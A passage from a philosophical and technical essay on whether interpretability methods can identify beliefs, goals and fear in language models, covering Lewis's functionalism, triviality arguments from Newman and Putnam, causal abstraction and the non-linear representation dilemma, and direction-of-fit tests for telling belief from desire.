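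Nobody can therefore identify a member of such a family entirely by itself, because a pattern in a network qualifies as a belief partly through its relations to whatever fills the role of a goal. A researcher who claims to have found a belief direction without explaining what it combines with to produce action has not yet shown that it is a belief.

There may be no set of states that satisfies a theory, or there may be several. If there is none, Lewis held that the theory's terms name nothing, as "phlogiston" turned out to name nothing. If several satisfy it equally well, he took the same view in 1970, but by 1994 he thought it might be better to treat the names as ambiguous. He thought scientists could reasonably hope that only one set would satisfy a theory, although ensuring this takes further knowledge. In one of his examples, a theory introduces hormones as whatever substances certain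 cells secrete to regulate certain reactions. Before biochemists can identify a hormone with a particular molecule, they may need to know that the gland secretes nothing else. Someone who identifies a model's belief with a particular direction likewise needs evidence that no other component does the same job.

### A thermostat with two readings

The thermostat that Chalmers described is simple enough to work through in full. It represents the room as 60 degrees and aims at 70. It heats when its dial setting, *s*, minus its sensor reading, *r*, is positive, and here the difference is 10.

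Suppose a theory of the thermostat has one clause, which concerns only effects: there are a belief *b* and a goal *g* such that the heater is on exactly when *g* − *b* is positive. The obvious solution is *b* = *r* and *g* = *s*, but *b* = −*s* and *g* = −*r* also works, because −*r* − (−*s*) = *s* − *r*. If the room is at 60 degrees and the dial is at 70, the thermostat on this second reading believes that the room is at minus 70 and wants it to be at minus 60. This reading predicts the heater perfectly, although it sounds absurd. If the sun warms the room to 75, the goal drops to minus 75, which is below the belief, and the heater goes off. If someone then turns the dial up to 80, the belief drops to minus 80 and the heater comes back on. Watching the heater for longer would not show which reading is right, because the two agree for every combination of *r* and *s*.

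A clause about causes rules out the swapped reading by requiring that, in normal conditions, the belief equals the temperature of the room. The sensor reading meets this requirement, but the negative of the dial setting fails it, because it changes when someone turns the dial and stays the same when the sun warms the room. The clause is a simple causal version of what philosophers call direction of fit, the idea that beliefs should match the world and desires are satisfied when the world comes to match them.

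There are many other candidates besides these two, and some of them are harder to exclude:

| Belief | Goal | Heater is on exactly when goal exceeds belief | Belief equals room temperature in normal conditions | Goal stays put when only the room changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | *s* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −*s* | −*r* | Yes | No | No |
| *r* + 5 | *s* + 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *r* | 2*s* − *r* | Yes | Yes | No |

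If the theory had required only that the belief rise and fall with the room's temperature, *r* + 5 would have qualified. Requiring the belief to equal the temperature excludes *r* + 5 but allows the odd goal in the last row, which drifts as the room warms. Once the theory also requires that the goal not change with the room's temperature, one pair remains. The belief has to be *r*, and the goal can depend only on the dial. Since the heater is on exactly when *r* is below *s*, the goal must be above the same readings that *s* is above, so it has to be *s*.

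The words "in normal conditions" allow for mistakes. Suppose the sensor reads two degrees too high. If the belief had to equal the room's temperature at all times, the theory would identify *r* − 2 as the belief and *s* − 2 as the goal. The thermostat would then have a true belief and a goal two degrees below the one on its dial. With the words "in normal conditions" included, it has a false belief and the goal on its dial. Someone has to decide which conditions are normal, and no manual specifies them for a language model.

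### When two names stand for two kinds

On this account, two kinds of state differ only if their clauses in the theory differ. If swapping two names throughout a theory leaves it unchanged, the theory gives no reason to think they name different kinds. The thermostat's belief and goal differ because only the belief changes with the room's temperature. Believing might differ from supposing in that a belief guides action whatever the goal, whereas someone who merely supposes that the bridge is down still drives across it. An experiment that never gives the model a chance to act on the proposition would miss this difference.

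Fear is a harder case. Suppose the only clauses about fear are that someone who fears an outcome thinks it may happen, wants it not to happen, and acts to prevent it. The clause about action already follows from those for belief and desire, since anyone who thinks a bridge may collapse and wants it to stand will tend to try to prevent the collapse. "Fear" would then be a name for a combination of belief and desire, and there would be no separate fear state to find.

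Fear is a separate kind of state only if at least one of the clauses that define it doesn't follow from the clauses for belief and goal. One candidate clause is that a threat changes how the subject processes later information. The bridge's insurer may share the engineer's belief that it could collapse, and have just as much reason to want it standing, yet hear a creak without treating it as a sign of collapse. Theories of fear differ on which such clauses are right. Lewis left open how far other states with content, such as wondering, need separate treatment and how far they reduce to patterns of belief and desire plus something without content.

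If the definition of fear includes a condition that is independent of belief and goal, fear can be a separate kind of state, but a particular model may have no state that meets the condition. A model could avoid dangerous actions because it predicts their outcomes and has a goal of preventing them, and that belief and goal would fully explain the avoidance. Evidence for a separate fear state would be a change in how the model treats later information, if its beliefs and goals alone would not produce that change.

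### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Block argued that functionalism must either attribute mental states to things that lack them, which he called liberalism, or deny them to things that have them, which he called chauvinism. Functionalists had themselves accused behaviourism of liberalism and the identity theory of chauvinism.

In Block's best-known case, the government of China gives a billion people two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state. Each person follows a simple rule, such as pressing a certain button when a certain letter is up and a certain signal arrives. For an hour, the system reproduces the functional organisation of a particular person. Block doubts that it has any mental states, especially felt ones.

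The doubt about feeling concerns consciousness, which is a separate question. If "belief" has Chalmers's wider sense, which doesn't require a mind, the case is a weak objection. The system would keep track of the artificial body's surroundings and use this to direct its movements, and it would have responded appropriately if the signals had been different, so there is little wrong with calling some of its states belief-like.

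Much simpler systems are a bigger problem. Block points out that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape recording of "Ouch" and two internal states that satisfy his miniature theory of pain. He also suggests that even a fuller common-sense theory might be true of the economy of Bolivia. A chat model trained to write "I'm frightened" whenever a user threatens to delete it would satisfy a theory that defines fear as the state that threats cause and that causes people to report fear. The problem is that such theories have too few clauses, and the obvious remedy is to add more.

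Analytic functionalists such as Lewis take the clauses that define a mental state's role from common sense. Psychofunctionalists take them from scientific psychology, which allows finer distinctions. A scientific theory might separate depression from listlessness where common sense can't, and it can drop categories for which there is no evidence, such as hysteria. The drawback is chauvinism, because a creature whose mind works like ours in outline but differs in detail will fail to satisfy clauses drawn from experiments on people. A theory of human fear might include a racing heart, which would rule out a language model before anyone had examined it. Critics add that if the science strays far enough from common sense, it will no longer be about belief and fear.

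It makes sense to start tests of language models with common-sense clauses, since these give "belief", "goal" and "fear" their meaning. Psychology can add clauses about how a state affects other processing, while those about hearts and glands can be left to the study of animals. Researchers should settle the list before they look at the model. Otherwise, they can confirm the opinion they started with, by dropping each clause the model fails if they are sympathetic or adding clauses until it fails if they are sceptical.

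Descriptions of inputs and outputs can also introduce circularity. Armstrong noted that "behaviour" can mean mere physical movement or action in a sense that already involves the mind, and that using the richer sense to define mental states would be circular. "The model deceived the user" uses the richer sense, because deceiving someone involves a belief and a goal. A bare list of tokens avoids this problem but is usually too fine-grained to be useful. Lewis offered an intermediate option, which is to describe a movement as one that would have sent a ball to a team-mate if there had been a ball and a team-mate in suitable positions, instead of calling it "kicking the ball to a team-mate". Similarly, a researcher can describe a model's output as a command that would delete the log file if someone ran it, and leave open why the model produced it.

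### States that nearly fit

Common-sense psychology probably contains mistakes, so there may be no state that fits all of it. Lewis allowed for this by letting a name refer to whatever comes closest to satisfying the theory, provided that it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. For example, if a detective's story puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when Y was there at 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but it is still obvious who Y is. Lewis suggested replacing the full list of platitudes with a weaker requirement that most of them hold. With ten platitudes and a threshold of eight, there are 56 ways to pass: one by satisfying all ten, ten by missing one, and 45 by missing two.

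Counting the clauses a reading satisfies can give the wrong result, however, because some clauses matter more than others. Most common-sense clauses about belief and desire describe how the two combine to produce action. The thermostat's swapped reading could satisfy a long list of these and score highly, failing only the one or two clauses that would show it is wrong. Clauses about what changes a state and what leaves it unchanged should therefore count for more than yet another clause confirming that the right action follows.

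The edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome is a near fit, since it gave the travel advice a believer would give but failed another test of the same belief. Lewis gave no exact threshold for "close enough" and expected the boundary to be vague. In such cases, reporting which clauses held and which failed is more informative than insisting on a yes or no. The even-number experiment described earlier produced a tie instead, because the steering result fitted three kinds of state equally well. The model may well have had only one of these, but the experiment gave no reason to prefer any of them.

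A system may be in a state even if it fails to show it on one occasion. Lewis defined states by their *typical* causes and effects, so a person with total paralysis can be in pain without showing any sign of it, and a perfect actor can show every sign without being in pain. A model trained to sound calm might be in a fear-like state while writing calmly, and a model playing a frightened character might write as if terrified without being in such a state. Only evidence about the inside of the model can separate these cases, and the state must still have its usual effects often enough for them to count as typical.

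### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies these theories to language agents, programs that wrap a language model in a system for storing memories and making plans. Its main examples are the characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character begins with a written backstory that includes its goals. As the character moves around, the program adds the character's observations to a running record in plain English, called a memory stream. The language model rates each memory's importance, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a daily plan that it can revise as things happen. One character, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning.

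Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a character to believe something if a sentence to that effect is in its memory stream, and to desire something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". They then go through the leading theories of belief and desire:

| Theory | What it takes to have beliefs and desires | Verdict on language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | The right tendencies to act and to enter other states | They have both |
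| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational, given those beliefs and desires | They have both |
| Wide dispositionalism | As for narrow dispositionalism, plus tendencies to have conscious experiences | At most borderline believers, if they aren't conscious |
| Representationalism | Stored representations with suitable causal powers | They have both |
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fill the common-sense roles | They have both |
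| Psychofunctionalism | States that fill roles in a science of human cognition | Perhaps neither |

They consider Lewis's theory an especially easy case, because Smallville's designers meant the sentences to work the way common sense takes beliefs and desires to work. This isn't circular, since locksmiths also design locks to have an unlocked state, and the locks really have one. But a file's name alone doesn't show that its contents are beliefs or desires. If the language model did not use the memory stream when planning, the sentences in it would not be beliefs, whatever the designers intended. A simple test would be to change the sentence about the party's date and see whether the invitations change.

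The verdict from narrow dispositionalism is less secure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote two definitions from Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, people desire an outcome if they are inclined to do what would produce it, supposing that their beliefs are true. They believe a proposition if they are inclined to do what would get them what they want, supposing that the proposition is true. Both definitions concern only action, and taken alone they do not rule out the swapped thermostat, because if a room really were at minus 70 degrees, turning on the heater would be a good way to bring it closer to minus 60. The Smallville characters avoid this problem because their observations go into the memory stream, which ties the sentences there to events in the town. The case for saying that they have beliefs therefore rests on how the sentences get there as well as on what the characters do.

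Smallville is of limited help in interpreting activations. Its characters' beliefs and desires are both English sentences in the same stream, and only the opening phrase "You desire that" distinguishes them. The phrase matters only because the language model treats sentences that begin with it differently from others. Something in the model's activations must therefore distinguish what a character wants from what it has observed, but it can't be identified from the files. When a model runs without such files, an interpreter doesn't even have the sentences to start from.

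### Where the list of kinds comes from

Under Lewis's method, none of the patterns in a model is a belief or a desire if no set of them comes close to satisfying the theory. This can rule out too much. Lewis held that either all the mental terms name something or none does, so a theory with a badly wrong account of fear could leave "belief" without anything to name. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a smaller theory of belief and desire first, then adding the clauses for fear and checking whether anything satisfies the larger theory.

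Given a theory that names belief, desire and fear, the method can either match states to those names or fail to, but it can't discover different categories. Suppose that a model has a single state that registers both threats and surprises and has the same effects in either case. The method might show that this state nearly fits the theory's description of fear, but it wouldn't show that "alarm at anything unexpected" describes the state better. To find that out, someone would have to write a rival theory with different names and see which theory the model satisfies more closely.

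The easier a good fit is to achieve, the less evidence it provides. A network has so many activations, and so many ways of grouping them, that some grouping might satisfy almost any short list of clauses.

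## Why a mapping to any role can always be found

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how easy it is to satisfy a description when the choice of grouping is completely free. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before, in *The Analysis of Matter*, that we learn only the structure of the external world from perception. On this view we know that things out there stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. Newman replied, and Russell conceded, that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it contains the right number of them. For example, the claim that some relation arranges four objects in a line, as "older than" arranges four sisters, is true of a spoon, a river, a debt and the planet Mars. If you write them down in any order, "comes earlier on the list" is a relation that arranges them in a line. Someone who learns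 that the claim is true has therefore learned only how many objects there are.

To claim more, Russell would have had to specify which relations count, and that goes beyond structure. A Ramsey sentence specifies some of them, because it keeps the ordinary meanings of words such as "causes" and "skin damage". But causal requirements are also easy to meet if people can define the states however they like, as Hilary Putnam argued sixty years after Newman.

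### A rock that runs a program

Putnam, who helped found functionalism and later turned against it, claimed in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, like Block's Coke machine. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's complete physical state never repeats, since radiation and gravity keep disturbing it. If we call its states during the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, we can define *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

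Chalmers replied that an implementation must support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock reproduces only one run of the machine. If the rock had been in state *a* on a slightly warmer day, nothing guarantees that it would have moved to *b*. If the machine has states that it did not enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a limited time. For a neural network, researchers can test the counterfactuals directly by changing an input or an activation and running the network again.

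The counterfactual requirement is weaker than it looks. Chalmers himself found that a system can meet it simply by keeping a record of all its inputs and having a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each sequence of inputs leaves the system in a different state, so one can map that state to whichever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. For example, a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives would, with a record and a dial, also implement a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

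Chalmers's remedy was to describe a computation as several interacting parts and to require a separate physical region for each. A fake implementation of a three-part computation would then have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He warned that the remedy fails if an "arbitrary global mapping" may determine each part's value from the state of the whole system.

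### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Causal abstraction, the framework behind interchange interventions, gives a precise test of whether a network implements an algorithm. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For example, the hierarchical equality task is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes *L*, whether the left pair matches, then *R*, whether the right pair matches, and then checks whether *L* equals *R*.

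A network probably won't store *L* in one neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, *φ*, which rewrites a layer's activation *h* as a new list of coordinates. The map must be reversible, so that no two activations get the same coordinates. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own block of coordinates. The block is part of the claim, because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents a variable. To test the block for *L*, a researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and does the following:

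1. Run the network on both inputs and compute *φ*(*h*) for each.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for *L* with the source's.
3. Apply the reverse map, *φ*⁻¹, to get an ordinary activation, and let the later layers finish the run.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

If both pairs match in the base but the left pair does not match in the source, the algorithm's answer changes from yes to no, and the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the two answers agree. Researchers usually find *φ* with distributed alignment search, which trains the map to make the answers agree as often as possible and then measures the accuracy on new cases.

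### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if *φ* may be any reversible function, this test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | Texts are finite strings of tokens |
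| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | This is almost certain for a transformer, the usual design for language models, when its weights are random |
| At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output | Language models seem able to produce every token, although theory allows exceptions |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
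| The network performs the task correctly | Researchers seldom study how a network does something it can't do |

A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network has memorised the hierarchical equality task. Its middle layer holds a serial number for each input and has some unused space, and its last layer looks up the answer for that number. No part of the network checks whether the left pair matches. A researcher can still choose a map that turns each activation into the serial number and a coordinate *L*, which is 1 if the input's left pair matches and 0 if it doesn't.

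She then replaces *L* with its value from another input. If the value is the same, nothing changes and the network gives the right answer. If it differs, the result is a combination of *L* and serial number that no input produces. The reverse map has to send this combination to some activation, so she picks one for which the last layer will look up the algorithm's answer. Each new combination needs its own activation, but activations are real numbers, so there are enough of them. The network scores 100 per cent, although the map both computed *L* and determined its effect.

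The variable could as easily have been called "fear". If an algorithm has a fear variable and gives the same answers as the network, a researcher using an unrestricted map can always find that variable in the network. Passing the test then shows only that the two give the same answers, which the researcher already knew. Putnam had reached a similar conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs, and he thought it reduced functionalism to behaviourism. The assumption that different inputs produce different activations serves the same purpose as Chalmers's record of inputs, and the unrestricted map is the kind of global mapping he warned about.

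### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They began with a small three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithms that compute *L* fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was easiest to find in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, itself a small reversible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variable was. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

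An algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it was harder to fit, staying at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest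 models after full training.

The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because it assumes that the network can do the task and they can't. The map must therefore have learned to do the task itself, using the later layers only to turn the activations it selected into names. It succeeded even on new test sentences if they used names from the training sentences, but its accuracy was low when the two sets had no names in common.

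Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can find whatever they look for if they allow any map, but they may miss what a network represents non-linearly if they allow only linear maps.

### Linear maps

Researchers usually restrict the mapping to linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes that a network stores the information it uses along directions in its activations, which is somewhat plausible because later layers can easily read information in that form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are among the known exceptions, because they record a symbol's position in the size of a vector. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable in non-linear form. If a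 model does store a goal that way, a linear search will miss it.

Linear maps can also make the wrong model fit best. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, simulated human-like judgements with each of twenty vision models, then checked whether the model that produced them fitted them best after a linear transformation. It did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of simulated trials.

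In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up to the theorem, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a linear map can make a model appear to use a causal variable that it doesn't. They looked in a Pythia model for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". The model's activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can link these directions so that swapping the subject's gender moves the activation along the verb direction. The trained map had a strong effect on the verb, although a model doesn't need to connect gender to verb number to produce correct English. This map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Rotations alone worked less consistently, but the paper proves that under stricter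 conditions they can also produce a false causal variable.

The same thing happened with a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to do this too. Replacing its carry value for 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 changed its answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the part of the activation mapped to the carry lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1 on average. Other components might have compensated for the deletion, and the model may carry the one in some other form, but it seems not to need the mapped variable.

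Most language models probably have one direction that distinguishes threatening text and another that makes cautious answers more likely. A linear map that combines the two could easily mislead a researcher searching for fear, because threats would activate the combined variable and the variable would produce caution, even if the model never uses the first direction to control the second. The researcher would need to delete the variable and check whether the model still becomes cautious when an ordinary threat appears.

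### Charging for complexity

Another approach allows non-linear maps but penalizes complex ones. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only once training was complete. This pattern would be expected if the map performs most of the computation at first and the network gradually learns to perform it.

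The approach assumes that networks keep the information they use in forms that are simple to extract. It also needs a rule for weighing accuracy against complexity. If one map scores 92 per cent and another scores 97 with twice as many layers, researchers have to decide which is the better account of the network. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to do so. They were inclined to favour linear maps in this experiment because the scores followed the model's actual performance, but said they could not formally justify the preference.

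### Controls and new cases

Researchers who used probes had faced the same trade-off. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, a version of the random-label check described earlier. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, probes identified parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, but were substantially more selective on the second. The extra accuracy on the first layer was therefore weak evidence that this layer represented parts of speech better. The method works only if accuracy on random labels is a fair measure of how much a probe could have memorised. Researchers have since adapted the method to causal abstraction.

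A random-network baseline keeps the labels and randomises the network's weights instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, because even random layers preserve a good deal of information about the words. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis on a randomised network, which would have exposed the perfect scores on the mango sentences.

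Using the baseline assumes that whatever the researcher is looking for comes from training. The paper itself calls it a low bar, and the false gender rule could well pass, since it exploits a verb direction that the model acquired in training. More specific comparisons can help, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model.

Testing a mapping on a new kind of case is often more demanding. Geiger and colleagues accept that the strange mappings in the theorem count as implementations, because they let a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. They deny that such mappings are good explanations, because a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations or after further training. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should also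 be able to solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. For a language model, a researcher could fit a map for belief on stories about cups and test it, unchanged, on questions about geography. This test assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for both, so a failure could also mean that it uses two narrower ones. The section on beliefs describes a study of how models route information about beliefs and reality that guards against spurious mappings.

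### Natural properties

David Lewis proposed a more general restriction in the 1980s, partly in answer to another of Putnam's arguments. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. Having a certain electric charge is highly natural, while being either a spoon or a river is not. When several interpretations fit what people say equally well, Lewis thought that their words refer to the more natural properties. This would rule out Newman's list and Putnam's "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and perhaps most of the maps in the theorem.

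Chalmers doubted that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out contrived mappings. The difficulty is especially clear in a neural network, where fundamental physics is little help in choosing between two functions of the same activations. A workable substitute is to count a quantity as natural for a network if the network's later layers respond to it uniformly. Chalmers considered a similar requirement, that a uniform causal mechanism lie behind each step of a computation, but he left the details open. Whether a quantity is natural can then be tested by experiment. The lookup-table network fails this test because its last layer responds to serial numbers, and *L* has no uniform effect on that layer.

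### Whether the restrictions beg the question

All these restrictions rest on assumptions that the test itself can't justify. These assumptions are about how a network encodes and uses information, so they don't make the mapping circular, as they would if they presupposed that the network has beliefs, goals or fears. A linear map can represent "alarm at anything unexpected" as easily as "fear", and a random-network baseline treats both alike. Researchers can therefore use the same restrictions to test whether rival categories fit better than the familiar ones.

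An assumption about how states are coded can still distort the comparison. Suppose a model stores its beliefs along single directions and its goals nonlinearly. A search limited to linear maps would find the beliefs and miss the goals, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no goals. Before concluding this, she should repeat the search with a slightly more flexible map and run the same controls on whatever it finds.

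## States that follow the world and states that change it

Even if the controls leave a researcher with one variable in a model that clearly concerns whether the bridge is closed, she still has to find out whether the model believes the bridge is closed or wants it closed. The best-known proposal for telling the two apart is direction of fit, introduced earlier as an addition to the theory of the thermostat. Philosophers have struggled to define it precisely without relying on the notion of belief it is meant to explain.

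### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. If the man's own list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it.

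Later philosophers took the detective's record as a model of belief and the shopping list as a model of desire. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points out that Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, not desires. Replacing them with desires matters because someone who wants sunshine and gets rain has made no mistake, and nobody thinks the world ought to fit a desire to commit murder.

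### Smith's definition

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in what the two states tend to do. He considered what happens when a subject has a perception with the content that not *p*:

- If the subject believes that *p*, the belief tends to lapse.
- If the subject desires that *p*, the desire tends to persist and to dispose the subject to bring *p* about.

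The driver and the saboteur in the earlier bridge example fit this pattern.

Sobel and Copp (2001) explain in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that the phrase "a perception with the content that not *p*" is used to avoid circularity. Saying that someone perceives *that* the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so a definition of belief can't use that notion. But she can have a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing it, if she takes the perception for an illusion.

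Sobel and Copp argue that this way of avoiding circularity makes the definition false. On a hot day the road ahead often seems to have puddles on it, but an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. A perception removes a belief only if the subject believes the perception is accurate, which brings belief back into the definition. They considered requiring that the subject judge the perception to be evidence, but that judgment is also a belief. They also considered allowing the new state to be any state with the content that not *p*. But a settled contentment with never having seen Paris can end the desire to see it, so a state that lapses in this way need not be a belief.

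One reply is that a tendency can exist without showing itself. Sugar is soluble even if it doesn't dissolve in saturated water, and something might likewise block a tendency in the driver's belief. Law (2007) considers and rejects this reply in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. A teacher draws two lines, measures them to check that they are equal, and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher still believes they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think that this belief has a tendency to disappear. A defender of Smith could answer that the measurement blocks the tendency, since without it the teacher might well have changed his mind. The definition would then need to exclude cases where the subject has other evidence, so it would again depend on how the subject weighs evidence.

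Some desires also lapse when Smith's definition says they should endure. Sobel and Copp imagine a fan who supports a football team only while it is winning. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's report that Indian women rated their health better than men did, although they were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew they could not get good care and had stopped wanting it.

### Norms in place of tendencies

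Perhaps direction of fit concerns how a state ought to behave. Lloyd Humberstone proposed in 1992 that the standard comes from the subject's own intentions about her attitudes. Frost sets out his two conditions as follows, where *B* stands for believing, *W* for wanting, and the slash for "given that":

Belief: Intend(¬*Bp* / ¬*p*)

Desire: Intend(*p* / *Wp*)

On Humberstone's account, someone who believes that *p* intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants *p* intends that *p* should come about. Frost objects that people can want things they have no intention of getting, such as a cigarette they wish they didn't crave. The account is also circular. An intention is itself a state directed at changing the world, so the definition assumes something very like desire, much as Smith's appeared to assume belief.

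Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, also criticises Humberstone but keeps the normative approach, locating the difference between belief and desire in the normative relations of the states themselves. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) likewise recommends a normative reading to Humeans, who hold that belief never motivates anyone without a desire, but cautions that their Kantian opponents could accept the same reading. Sobel and Copp argue against all such accounts that a state ought to answer to evidence because it is a belief, so beliefs and desires must already differ in some other way that explains why different norms apply to them. This objection is especially strong for neural networks, because a researcher can measure what a vector does but not what it ought to do.

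Sobel and Copp do not reject functionalism. They expect the roles of beliefs and desires to differ in many ways, including how they enter into inference, and think no single contrast will capture all these differences. Direction of fit can still supply some clauses in a longer theory.

### What changes the state and what the state changes

A researcher can describe a language model's input without using any mental words, because the input is a string of tokens. She can also define evidence by its track record outside the model. A road authority's bulletin is evidence that the bridge is closed if, where the model is used, such bulletins usually appear when bridges are closed. The model might still treat the bulletin as fiction or as an instruction, but she can vary the source and see whether the variable moves more for an official bulletin than for a short story. Sobel and Copp's dilemma then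 becomes a practical problem of choosing inputs.

Suppose a model plans routes for a haulage firm and can send requests to the road authority. A researcher can use an upstream information test to find out what changes one of the model's internal variables. The researcher keeps the firm's instructions fixed and switches a bulletin about a bridge between "open" and "closed", then keeps the bulletin fixed and switches whether the firm wants the bridge closed. A belief-like state should change with the bulletin but not with the firm's wishes, while a goal-like state should change with the wishes and persist even when the bulletin says the bridge is open.

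In a downstream use test, the researcher sets the variable with an interchange intervention, gives the model several different jobs, and observes what the variable changes. If the state works like a belief that the bridge is closed, the model should send lorries another way but direct a film crew that needs an empty bridge straight to it. If the state works like a goal of closing the bridge, the model should ask the authority to close it and look for another method when the authority refuses.

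| | Raising it makes the model act as if the bridge were closed | Raising it makes the model try to get or keep the bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| It follows bulletins about the bridge | Belief-like | Ambiguous: one state doing both jobs, or a belief combined with a standing goal |
| It persists when bulletins say the bridge is open | Ambiguous: a stubborn belief, a supposition or a premise in a story | Goal-like |

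The upper-right cell is ambiguous because a belief can produce action very reliably through a goal that is always present. In Law's example, anyone who comes to believe that the building is on fire is immediately motivated to warn others and leave, and Humeans explain this by the desire to stay alive. Researchers can help separate the possibilities by changing the goal. If the model stops trying to keep the bridge closed once the firm no longer cares whether it is closed, the state was probably a belief that had been combining with the firm's goal. If the model keeps trying after every change of goal the researcher can think of, it becomes more likely that a single state acts as both belief and goal.

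In the lower-left cell, the state guides action as a belief does but doesn't respond to contrary evidence. Some human beliefs are like this too. Most people would go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever they saw. A supposition, unlike a belief, should disappear when the task that called for it ends. To tell the two apart, the researcher can start a new task in the same conversation and see whether the model still routes lorries away from the bridge.

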